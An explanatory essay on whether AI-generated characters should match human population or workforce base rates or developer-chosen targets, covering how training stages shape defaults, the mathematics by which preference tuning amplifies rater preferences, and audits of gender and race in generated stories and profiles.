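# Should open-ended AI generation mirror human base rates or developer ideals?

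## What the question is and how a model acquires its defaults

In open-ended generation, an AI system responds to a request that has many acceptable answers, such as a request for a story, an invented customer profile or a picture of "a doctor". Someone who asks a chatbot for "a story about a plumber" has specified only an occupation, but the plumber also needs a sex, a name, a home town and a problem to deal with. The language model behind the chatbot, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, fills in these details. A model's default output is what it produces when the prompt leaves a feature unspecified.

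If a user asks a model to invent a plumber without specifying a gender, the plumber's gender depends on the model's defaults. The user can also ask for something other than the default, and steerability is how reliably the model then produces it. One view is that defaults should match base rates, where a base rate is the share of a group or event in a named human population. If 3% of plumbers are women, then about 3% of invented plumbers should be women too. Another view is that the developer should choose a mix it can defend, regardless of the current labour market, and train the model towards it. Both views have to account for the unplanned changes that training can also make to defaults.

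### Counting over many runs

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an invented character has no true identity for the model to get wrong, so no single story is an error. But if we run the plumber prompt 1,000 times, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier stories cannot influence later ones, we can count how many plumbers are women, how many are Hispanic, how many live in a small town and how many stories end happily.

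Estimating a model's defaults reliably takes many runs. Suppose a model drew its plumbers at random from a population that is 3.1% women. Ten stories with one plumber each would include no women plumbers about 73% of the time, so an all-male batch of ten is weak evidence that the model underrepresents women. A thousand stories would include about 31, and chance would rarely take the count below 20 or above 42, so a count of zero or 400 would need another explanation.

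Many stories never mention a character's ethnicity or religion. Zheng and colleagues therefore separate the share of outputs that reveal the attribute in a usable form from the mix of identities among those outputs. They also bar their labelling software from inferring identity from a name or an occupation, since that would bring the software's own stereotypes into the count.

A model's outputs can differ from a comparison population in several ways. A shift is a change in a group's or theme's average share. Suppose women make up 20% of one occupation and 80% of another. If the model's characters are 30% and 90% women, women have gained ten points in both occupations and the gap between the two is unchanged. Exaggeration widens the gap. At 5% and 95%, the average is the same, but the occupations look more segregated than they are. Concentration, called mode collapse in the technical literature,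 means that outputs cluster on a few answers. A thousand stories about plumbers could include the right share of women and still use only two first names and one plot. Concentration can also cause exaggeration, because a model that always chose the more likely sex for each occupation would turn 20% and 80% into 0% and 100%.

### Possible targets

A target distribution is the mix of outputs that someone wants a model to produce over many runs of the same prompt. The candidate targets differ widely, even for something as simple as the share of women.

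| Candidate target | Women among invented US plumbers | Women among invented US chief executives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining distribution | Whatever share the model learned from its corpus | Whatever share the model learned from its corpus |
| Current workforce | 3.1% | 33.0% |
| Characters in human-written stories | Depends on which stories one counts | Depends on which stories one counts |
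| Resident population | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Equal split | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Developer's chosen ideal | Any figure the developer will defend | Any figure the developer will defend |

The workforce figure for plumbers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, an annual US government table. Zheng and colleagues give the percentages for chief executives and add the option of having no target. The pretraining distribution is how often each kind of content would appear if the model only continued text the way it learned to from its original corpus. This distribution need not match the workforce, because people do not write about plumbers in proportion to their numbers, or human fiction, because most of a corpus is not fiction.

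An equal split depends on the list of categories, so it assumes more than it appears to. Two sexes get half each, and four ethnic groups get a quarter each, regardless of their size. Zheng and colleagues observe that dividing one category into two raises the combined share of the people in it, although nothing about those people has changed.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three terms that audits often treat as the same. A reference is a record of what some population looks like. A comparator is any distribution used to score a model's output. A target is a comparator adopted as the standard for a stated use, and adopting one requires a reason. Outputs can show what mix a model produces but not what mix it ought to produce, a gap Zheng and colleagues call the missing-target problem. They accept workforce shares as a target where the purpose is to reproduce a workforce, as in a labour-market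 simulation or a historical reconstruction. They want a separate argument for applying those shares to a character in a present-day setting. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, likewise compare models with labour statistics while treating those statistics as "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal". Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, leave the choice to the user of an image generator, who can declare an equal split, national or global statistics, or a mix of their own. Their system then checks the images against that choice.

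The argument is older than chatbots. In 2015 Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked what a search engine should show someone who looks for pictures of, say, a construction worker. They described three models of representation:

- The stereotype model exaggerates the existing imbalance, or leaves an existing exaggeration in place. An occupation with 75% men would get more than 75% men in its pictures. Kay and colleagues thought users might rate such results highly, at the price of less accurate beliefs about who does the job and of stereotypes that can limit careers.
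- The reality model matches the labour statistics. They expected it to cost little in perceived quality and perhaps to improve people's estimates over time.
- The balanced model moves every occupation to an equal split or closer to one. They expected users to like the results less at first, but thought that long exposure might loosen the association between an occupation and a sex.

Kay and colleagues declined to say which model a designer should adopt. Van der Linden and colleagues later extended the typology to five patterns. The typology also applies to text generation, with one complication. A search engine retrieves existing pictures, so its designers can also aim to reflect the available pictures accurately, whatever the workforce looks like. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the pretraining distribution, so "just reflect the data" and "just reflect reality" are different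 instructions.

### Which humans, and when

The plumber prompt has no single set of human base rates to match. It names no country, and a chatbot may answer it for people in dozens of them. Even within the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups plumbers with pipefitters and steamfitters. That group had about 624,000 people in 2025, of whom 86.5% were White, 7.1% Black, 2.8% Asian and 30.3% Hispanic. Those shares add up to more than 100% because the Bureau counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so anyone trying to match them in generated stories would first have to decide how the categories overlap. Some of the categories would hardly make sense outside the United States.

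Base rates also vary by year and source. Data USA's *Plumbers, pipefitters, and steamfitters*, a web page that compiles public statistics, puts women at 2.05% of the same occupation in 2024, a third below the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 3.1% for 2025, and Hispanic workers at 24.8%. The Bureau warns that its 2025 figure is not strictly comparable with other years, because the federal government shutdown prevented data collection in October and it averaged the other eleven months. *Numbers Matter*, a briefing on women in construction from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, repeats the 3.1% with a similar caution. The two sources differ by only about ten stories in a thousand for the plumber's sex, which matters little. For ethnicity they differ by 55 in a thousand, enough that a model matching one source would miss the other.

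A larger ambiguity is whether "human" refers to the people in the story or to the people who write stories. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 66.8% of employed US writers and authors in 2025 were women and 7.0% were Hispanic. Among plumbers the figures were 3.1% and 30.3%. The figures for writers describe authors, not their characters, so they do not measure how often a human author makes a plumber a woman. Measuring that requires counting characters, and the result depends on whose stories are included. Published novels have passed through agents and editors, unlike fan fiction, school exercises and stories on web forums. Most people who write these unpublished kinds of stories are missing from the Bureau's figures, which cover only people who write as a job.

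Some features of a story or image have no base rate. The labour data used by van der Linden and colleagues cover only two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, so their comparison is limited to those categories. No census records how often plumbers' days end happily, so the share of stories with a happy ending can't be checked against workforce data. Plots and settings can be compared only with those in stories written by people. Nizam and Davis meet the same problem with prompts such as "a happy person". Their system returns no statistics for these and defaults to an equal split across skin tones unless the user chooses something else.

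### Where the defaults come from

A chatbot acquires its defaults over several stages of training, and different people or machines supply the material at each stage. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data for every stage and the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at particular points in its training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole sequence in *Olmo 3*.

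In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus of web pages, academic papers and computer code. Few of the people who wrote this material had a language model in mind, and the developers decide how much of it to use. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, document length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, all in English, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Web pages make up 76.1% of the final mix. To set the balance of topics, the team trained many small trial models and favoured the mixtures that did best on a set of test tasks, which sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software. An automatic classifier, whose examples of good text included chatbot conversations and answers to questions, rated the pages, and the team repeated the highest-rated ones up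 to seven times.

Developers' choices have thus already made the pretraining distribution differ from what people write. Any of those choices could change how often plumbers appear and in what sort of text, though none was about plumbers.

The result is a base model, meaning the model before any further training. It continues text and does not reliably answer requests. For example, given "Write a story about a plumber", it may continue with a list of other writing exercises. Base models are not always trained only on human writing. The Olmo 3 developers follow pretraining with a phase called midtraining, which uses 100 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words). About 6% of these tokens come from synthetic examples of instructions and responses. A shorter phase on long documents then completes the base model.

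Post-training is all training after that point. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. People can write these answers, but often another model does. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused most of the Olmo 3 post-training recipe, reports an SFT dataset of 2.1 million examples. About one in seven comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. In such data, members of the public choose what to ask for and a model writes the replies. An example story teaches the model how to respond to a request for a story, and also gives it particular characters, a setting and an ending to imitate.

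Preference tuning comes next, and it trains the model on judgements that one answer is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. The standard forms of both methods are based on a formula that rewards preferred answers while keeping the model close to its starting point.

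The pairs of answers used in preference training may not reflect any person's opinion. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues assembled pairs for 200,000 prompts without asking anyone to compare the answers. The preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from a far smaller model in the same family. They reasoned that a model can learn from a clear contrast in quality even when imitating the better answer no longer helps. But if the larger model also gives its characters different names or ends its stories differently, the pairs contain those differences too.

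The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 checker returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not, and for code it runs tests. No program can check a story in this way, so strict RLVR never scores one. But about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts at this stage of the reasoning model's training were general chat, and for open-ended requests a language model, again Qwen3 32B, scored quality from 0 to 1. WildChat contains a great deal of role play, and one character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 examples. The developers cut every character to at most ten appearances.

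### Who chose the change

Suppose women make up 3% of the plumbers in a base model's stories and 40% of those in the finished chatbot's. The change could have several causes. The developer may have wanted it and written example stories with more women in the trades. That is deliberate steering, a developer's intentional change to who or what appears in default outputs. Or the developer may have asked raters only which of two stories was better, and the raters may have found the stories about women fresher. In that case the raters' tastes caused the change, even if nobody at the company had a view about plumbers. Finally, nobody may have had a preference, and the change may have come from a filter that removed forums where tradesmen discuss their work, or from a tendency in the model that wrote the preferred answers.

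Counting the outputs won't show which of these histories produced them, since each ends at 40%. Finding out requires other evidence, such as a developer's written policy, the training data, or results from running the same prompt on checkpoints from before and after each stage. The history also affects which arguments apply. An argument for letting developers pursue an ideal supports deliberate steering, but not a shift that came from a filter. The complaint that a company has imposed its values on users doesn't apply if the company did not know that the shift had happened.

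The categories can overlap. A cap on recurring characters is an intentional change to the training data, but its stated purpose was to balance the data, with no goal for the names in finished stories. A developer who discovers an accidental shift and releases the model anyway has also made a kind of decision. In *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington news release about the image-search study, co-author Sean Munson accepted that designers might reach a range of conclusions, but said he would feel better if they were "making conscious choices".

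## Theory: why preference tuning moves the output distribution

Preference tuning can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in a model's defaults. Any feature that tends to appear more often in the stories raters prefer can become more common. In simple cases, we can calculate the size of the increase from the objective, the quantity that training is meant to maximize.

### The objective and its solution

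The standard objective combines a reward, which is a score for how much raters would like an output, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The starting model is usually the one that comes out of SFT. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the new model's outputs. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The developer sets β, and a smaller β weakens the penalty.

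Without the KL penalty, nothing in the training objective would favour varied outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse".

At the optimum, an output's reward minus β times the logarithm of its probability ratio must be the same for every output. If it were higher for one story than for another, moving a little probability to the first story would improve the total. Rearranging this condition gives the solution:

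new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication one rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An output that the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

Some papers use the inverse of the β defined here. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) multiply the divergence by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. A β of 0.1 in the objective above is equivalent to a β of 10 in those papers.

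### How a 55–45 preference becomes a majority

Suppose the starting model makes 10% of its plumbers women, and raters who compare a story about a woman plumber with one about a man choose the woman's story 55% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat "woman" and "man" as the only two outputs.

Most preference tuning uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that raters choose one output over another equal exp(difference in reward). Here the odds are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so the difference in reward is about 0.20. The solution then multiplies the starting odds by (0.55/0.45)^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 7.4, so the starting odds of 1 to 9 become 0.83 to 1, and women make up 45% of generated plumbers. At β = 0.05 the multiplier is about 55 and the share is 86%.

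The model stops at 45% in the first case because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. Moving from 10% to 45% raises the average reward by 0.071 and incurs a penalty of 0.041. Moving from 10% to 86% would raise the reward by 0.153 but incur a penalty of 0.159, so the result would be worse than staying at 10%.

The table gives the share of women among plumbers after preference tuning, always from a starting share of 10%.

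| Raters choose the woman's story | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 times in 100 | 1.5% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 50 times in 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 51 times in 100 | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 55 times in 100 | 45% | 86% | over 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) states the general result as Proposition 3.1. If a share p of raters prefers one of two outputs, the optimal model produces that output with probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β). In the proof, a perfectly fitted reward model reproduces the raters' split, and the solution above raises that split to the power 1/β. The result covers both RLHF and DPO, which have the same optimum. With more than two outputs, p becomes the share of raters who like an output best, provided that a single reward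 scale can describe everyone's choices.

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises raters' preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% of raters prefer one of two equally likely outputs, a model trained at β = 0.1 produces that output 99.9999% of the time. At β = 1, the model would produce it 80% of the time, matching the raters' split. But a β that large would also keep the model close to its starting point in every other respect, so they propose a training method that controls the variety of outputs separately from their closeness to the starting model.

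Powers this high make it hard to reach a chosen mix through preference data alone. At β = 0.01, a developer who starts from 10% women and wants between 40% and 60% would need raters who choose the woman's story between 50.45 and 50.65 times in 100. They also make a large shift poor evidence of a strong opinion among raters. Raising the share of women from 3% to 40% requires raters to choose the woman's story about 58 times in 100 at β = 0.1, and fewer than 51 times in 100 at β = 0.01.

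### Features that raters never judged

In practice, raters like some stories about women plumbers more than others. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their result holds for any feature that a text either has or lacks. Tuning increases the feature's share of outputs only if the starting model's outputs with the feature have a higher average exp(reward/β) than those without it.

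Averaging exponentials gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a few exceptional texts can determine whether a group's share rises or falls. Suppose every story about a man has a reward of 0. Of the stories about women, 99% are slightly worse, at −0.05, and 1% are much better, at 0.5. The average reward is lower for stories about women, and at β = 1 their share falls from 10% to 9.6%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 19%, and the top 1% now accounts for 71% of the stories about women. Tuning on the same raters' preferences would therefore reduce the share of stories about women at one setting and nearly double it at the other, where those stories would also become more alike.

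Preference tuning can change how often a story's plumber is a woman without anyone choosing that change or noticing the plumber's sex. For example, if the starting model puts more stock jokes into its stories about men, and raters dislike the jokes, tuning makes women more common.

Preference tuning can also shift the output distribution without human raters. Suppose preference pairs are built like Olmo 3's, with the preferred answers coming from a larger model and the rejected ones from a smaller model. Suppose also that the larger model makes the plumber a woman in 12% of its stories and the smaller model in 8%. Among pairs with one woman and one man, the woman's story would be preferred 61% of the time. If training could tell the answers apart only by the plumber's sex, then at β = 0.1 a starting share of 10% women would rise to 91%. Actual answers differ in many other ways that explain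 the preference better, so the true effect would be smaller, but the final share could still be far outside the two models' range of 8% to 12%.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

So far the change has come from differences in how much raters like particular content. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe another cause, which operates even among stories of equal quality. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. A base model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so the probability it assigns to an answer is a rough measure of how familiar the answer will seem. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

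reward = quality + α × ln(starting probability)

where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Put this into the solution, and the term exp(α × ln(starting probability)/β) simplifies to the starting probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the starting probability that was already there gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

If several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels and only the power remains. Any positive α makes the power greater than one, which enlarges the lead of the answer that was already most likely. With a power of 2, a 10% share of women among plumbers would fall to 1.2%. Two occupations with 20% and 80% women would move to about 6% and 94%, which exaggerates the difference between them as well as concentrating each on its majority gender. First names can concentrate even faster because there are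 so many alternatives. If a model uses one name in 4% of its stories and 48 others in 2% each, a power of 5 raises the leading name to 40%.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer that was more probable under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. When two answers differed in familiarity by one standard deviation, the odds that raters favoured the more familiar one were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high as for equally familiar answers. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.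 One of these datasets used GPT-4's judgements instead of people's, so the preference may not be limited to humans.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A base model may give one answer a higher probability because it is better written, and raters may prefer it for the same reason. The measured α could therefore partly reflect real differences in quality.

The measured α of 0.57 also has to be rescaled before it goes into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For stories of 300 tokens, α has to be divided by 300, which gives a power of only about 1.02 at β = 0.1. If two stories are identical except for the plumber's sex, and the starting model makes the man nine times as likely, a power of 1.02 would lower the share of women from 10% to about 9.6%.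 Using 0.57 directly would give a power of 6.7 and all but eliminate women plumbers.

Familiarity can still matter a great deal across a whole story. At β = 0.1, tuning raises the odds of 1.42 to the tenth power, which is about 33, so a story that is one standard deviation more familiar throughout would become much more likely relative to others. On these figures, the preference for familiar text explains why phrasing and plot converge better than it explains a change in one detail, unless that detail usually comes with a conventional story.

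### When a minority becomes a majority

Raising probabilities to a power above one never changes their order. If nine in ten plumbers in a model's stories are men before preference tuning, and the choice is between a man and a woman, the preference for familiar text can only increase the men's share. So if the women's share rises from 10% to 60%, either the stories about women had higher rewards for another reason, or the model's training data changed at the SFT stage.

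The test is informative in only one direction, because a fall from 10% to 1.5% could come from either a preference for familiar text or raters who choose the woman's story 45 times in 100.

The test is also less strict for whole stories than for a one-word answer. The formula raises the probability of each text to a power, and a group's share is the sum over its texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that a smaller group can overtake a larger one if its texts are fewer and individually more probable. Suppose a model has one story about a woman plumber, with probability 40%, and three about men, with 20% each. Squaring gives 0.16 for the story about the woman and 0.04 for each story about a man, which add up to 0.12. After rescaling, the share of stories about women rises from 40% to 57%. To apply the test to stories, a researcher would need to check that the starting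 model's stories about the minority were not much more repetitive than its stories about the majority.

The right baseline for measuring the effect of preference tuning is the checkpoint immediately before it, because SFT may already have changed the shares through a simpler mechanism, imitation of example answers. If 40% of the plumbers in those examples are women, a model that fits the examples perfectly will also produce 40%. SFT can therefore turn a minority into a majority without any preference data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT does not inherently reduce variety. Outputs can end up too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning can correct either problem.

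### Why the optimum often has a single answer

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that concentration is often the correct solution to the objective, so better data or more computing power would not prevent it. At the optimum, the logarithm of the ratio between any two outputs' probabilities equals its starting value plus the difference in reward divided by β. If two outputs start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-reward one ends up more than 10^43 times as likely. Open-ended requests are especially prone to this concentration because two good stories will almost never have exactly the same score.

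Equal rewards do not restore variety either. The difference in reward is zero, so the two outputs keep their starting ratio at any value of β. If a checker accepts two answers and the starting model produces one 15 times as often as the other, the optimal model does too.

Two outputs with unequal starting probabilities become equally likely only if the rarer one's reward is higher by exactly β times the logarithm of their starting ratio. For the plumbers at β = 0.1, raters would have to choose the woman's story about 55.5 times in 100. Most plumbers would be men below that figure and women above it. GX-Chen and colleagues use this condition to give every output above a quality threshold a bonus that cancels its disadvantage in starting probability, so that the optimum spreads probability evenly over those outputs. When they trained a small model on chat prompts, it produced 4.1 to 4.6 distinct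 kinds of answer per test prompt, depending on the form of the penalty, compared with 3.9 for the same algorithm without the bonus. A separate measure of difference in meaning hardly changed.

Even with this remedy, somebody has to decide what to equalise. If the model had ten times as many acceptable stories about men as about women, giving each story the same probability would make it write about men ten times as often.

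The paper's title overstates its mathematical result. GX-Chen and colleagues show examples where several answers keep substantial probability when the penalty weight β is large enough. Their argument is about the weak penalties developers commonly use.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the optimum, but actual training can fall short of it or miss it in a particular direction. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. At the optimum, the model would have kept its starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Under the ordinary objective, however, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

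Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for this kind of collapse. The model learns from its own samples, so answers that appear more often are reinforced more often. Among equally good answers, one that starts out slightly more common therefore becomes more common still. Their analysis applies to reinforcement learning that maximises reward alone. A divergence penalty counteracts this feedback, but some developers run RLVR without one, and then nothing in the objective preserves the starting ratio between correct answers. Which of them survives can depend on small early advantages.

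The factor 1/β magnifies errors in the reward model as well as real preferences. Suppose raters have no preference about the plumber's sex, and the reward model learns from 1,000 comparisons. Chance alone will move the observed split at least one percentage point away from 50–50 more than half the time. At β = 0.01, a one-point error would change a 10% share of women to 86% or 0.2%, depending on its direction. More comparisons would reduce this error, but they would not remove preferences that raters really have, including the preference for familiar text.

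Magnifying the majority's choice can be useful when disagreement is mostly error, because a model that always follows the majority then makes fewer mistakes than a typical rater. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably noise. Reducing mistakes is a good reason to sharpen the answer to a factual question, but it doesn't apply to the sex of an invented plumber, where neither answer is a mistake.

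Finally, the formula leaves out any effect that training on one prompt has on others. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so preference data about office emails could change the plumber stories, and so could RLVR on mathematics. Dierking and colleagues found that training models on multiple-choice questions about cultural values also changed the models' positions in free-form answers.

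## Audits: who appears in generated stories and profiles

In an audit, researchers run the same prompt many times on a finished model, count who appears and compare the counts with a human population. They do not need the training data, so they can audit commercial chatbots as well as open models. Since 2023, audits have repeatedly found that the default demographics of generated characters are far from US population or labour statistics. Models overrepresent some groups and underrepresent others, and the direction also varies with the kind of character and the language of the prompt.

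### Women in stories about work

Recent models often write about women when an English prompt asks for a character with a job. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta for "a story opening and setting, including the full name of the main character", and specified the character's occupation. They started 75 separate conversations for each of 106 occupations, which gave 7,950 stories per model. Software inferred each character's sex from the first name, and it matched the team's hand labels for 98.8% of a 3,000-story sample.

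Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. Averaged over all occupations, men's share of the characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, depending on the model. Because the count relies on first names, a model that reuses a few names can produce extreme figures. For example, a model that called nearly every architect Elias would appear to write almost only male architects.

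The additional women did not erase the differences between occupations. A model can add women to every occupation and still give electricians a much larger share of men than nurses. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in each model's stories, then compared this ranking with labour data and with ratings, published by Kennison and Trofe in 2003, of how male or female each occupation seemed to people. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the proportion of pairs of occupations that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. Averaged over the ten models, tau was 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the labour data, and all ten models were closer to the ratings.

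The difference between the two figures is small. Ignoring ties, the models put about 82% of pairs of occupations in the same order as the ratings and 78% in the same order as the labour data. Some of this difference may come from the categories, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines writers and authors in one figure, while the ratings treat them separately. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the occupations, so it cannot show whether the models exaggerated the differences between them.

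Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, found a similar female majority using different prompts and a different counting method. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for a persona or a biography of someone in each of 63 occupations, 100 times per prompt, and inferred sex from pronouns and titles such as "Mr." On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, and the two newer models did so more than GPT-3.5. In many occupations where women are already the majority, their share rose to between 90% and 100% in the generated text. A developer aiming for an equal split would have lowered those shares.

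In the first version of their paper, Mickel and colleagues noted that the share of women had hardly changed for manual workers such as technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters. Non-binary characters remained rare. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 produced none, and GPT-4o-mini exceeded the estimated US population share of 1.6% in only 12 of the 63 occupations.

In other formats and languages, men are the majority. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, had eight models write material for films, podcasts and other media about an American, Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian person in one of 22 jobs or household roles. They also asked the models, and 695 people in the four countries, who usually performs each role. The general-purpose models' direct answers mostly agreed with the survey and put the average male share at 44%, but the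 share in the media they generated was 66%. For cooks, it was 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the generated media. The size of the gap is approximate because the study converted verbal answers into percentages ("most often men" became 75%).

For the three countries outside the US, the shift towards men was small and statistically insignificant with English prompts, but much larger with Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili prompts. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results to the roles, nationalities and languages in their prompts, and to the two teams' different ways of inferring sex. Inferring sex is harder in Yoruba and Swahili because their pronouns do not distinguish men from women, so a classifier has to rely on names and other cues.

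Kazemi and colleagues also tested whether adding instructions to the prompts could steer the models. When they asked for balanced representation, or told the models not to default to a male protagonist, seven of the eight models overshot towards women. With GPT-5.1, the request for balance changed the correlation with the survey from 0.45 to −0.22, so the roles that respondents associated with women became slightly more likely than other roles to go to a man. Telling the models to match the actual demographics of the role did not reliably improve the results. Users can therefore change a default by asking, but may not get the mix they asked for.

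### Race and ethnicity

Audits of race have produced opposite results at different times. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 in late 2023. The prompts described "American" students, workers, friends and couples. The team estimated race from first names, using Florida voter records in which people state their own race. If 75% of voters with a name are White, each character with that name counts as 0.75 of a White character. On this measure, 71% to 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and the type of story, compared with about 59% of the US population. Women were only slightly more common than in the population.

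Van der Linden and colleagues later found that White people made up a far smaller share of generated profiles than of the 2023 US workforce. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of people in 41 US occupations, and required each profile to state a gender and an ethnicity. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, or 1,000 from DeepSeek. They report a total of over 1.5 million profiles, but these numbers give about 1.27 million.

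| Group | Average difference from the workforce, in points | Shift at the median occupation, in points | Slope compared with an exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |
| Women | Slightly positive | −6.1 | +0.17 |

These results do not prove that models changed between the two audits. Both audits include a version of GPT-4, and their different methods could have affected the results. Shieh and colleagues inferred race from names in short stories, whereas van der Linden and colleagues required the model to state an ethnicity. A model that usually calls its characters Sarah and John may still choose varied ethnicities when it has to state them.

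Part of the White shortfall comes from labelling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts Hispanic workers both as Hispanic and under a race, while the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of profiles. As a result, the average differences between the profiles and the labour data for the four groups add up to −11 points instead of zero. Consistent labelling might remove about a third of the White shortfall, but the remainder would still be large.

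### Separating shift, exaggeration and concentration

The last two columns of the table come from a regression. Imagine a chart with one dot per occupation, with women's share of the real workforce on the horizontal axis and their share of the generated profiles on the vertical axis. If a model matched the workforce exactly, every dot would lie on the diagonal. Van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to the dots:

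log-odds of the generated share = α + β × (workforce share − median workforce share)

The log-odds of a share p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The last term is zero at the median occupation, so α is the log-odds of the fitted share there. The shift is the fitted share minus the real one. For women, α was −0.85, which corresponds to a fitted share of 29.9%. The real share at the median occupation is about 36%, so the shift is −6.1 percentage points.

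β sets the steepness of the curve, and a curve steeper than the diagonal means exaggeration. For women β was 13.26. On the fitted curve, an occupation with 15% women in the workforce has about 3% in the profiles, and one with 60% has about 91%.

A curve like this can lie below the diagonal at the median occupation and above it elsewhere, so models can add women on average and still have a negative shift. The sign of the shift for women is fairly uncertain. GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek each had a positive shift of 7 to 11 points. Gemini had a shift of −7.6 points, even though it reversed the majority sex in ten occupations, more than any other model. For example, 85% of its software developers were women, compared with 20% in the workforce. Gemini's shift may be negative partly because the regression gives less weight to occupations with an unusually strong influence on the curve.

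For race, the two columns show differences that don't appear in the averages. The Asian shift at the median occupation is small, but the slope is very steep because the models concentrated Asian people in a few professions. The Asian share of Mistral's biologists, for example, was 87 percentage points higher than the real share. The curve for Black workers is flatter than the diagonal because almost no Black people appeared in most occupations, however many work in them, so it doesn't suggest weaker stereotypes as a flatter curve normally would. The exceptions included GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers.

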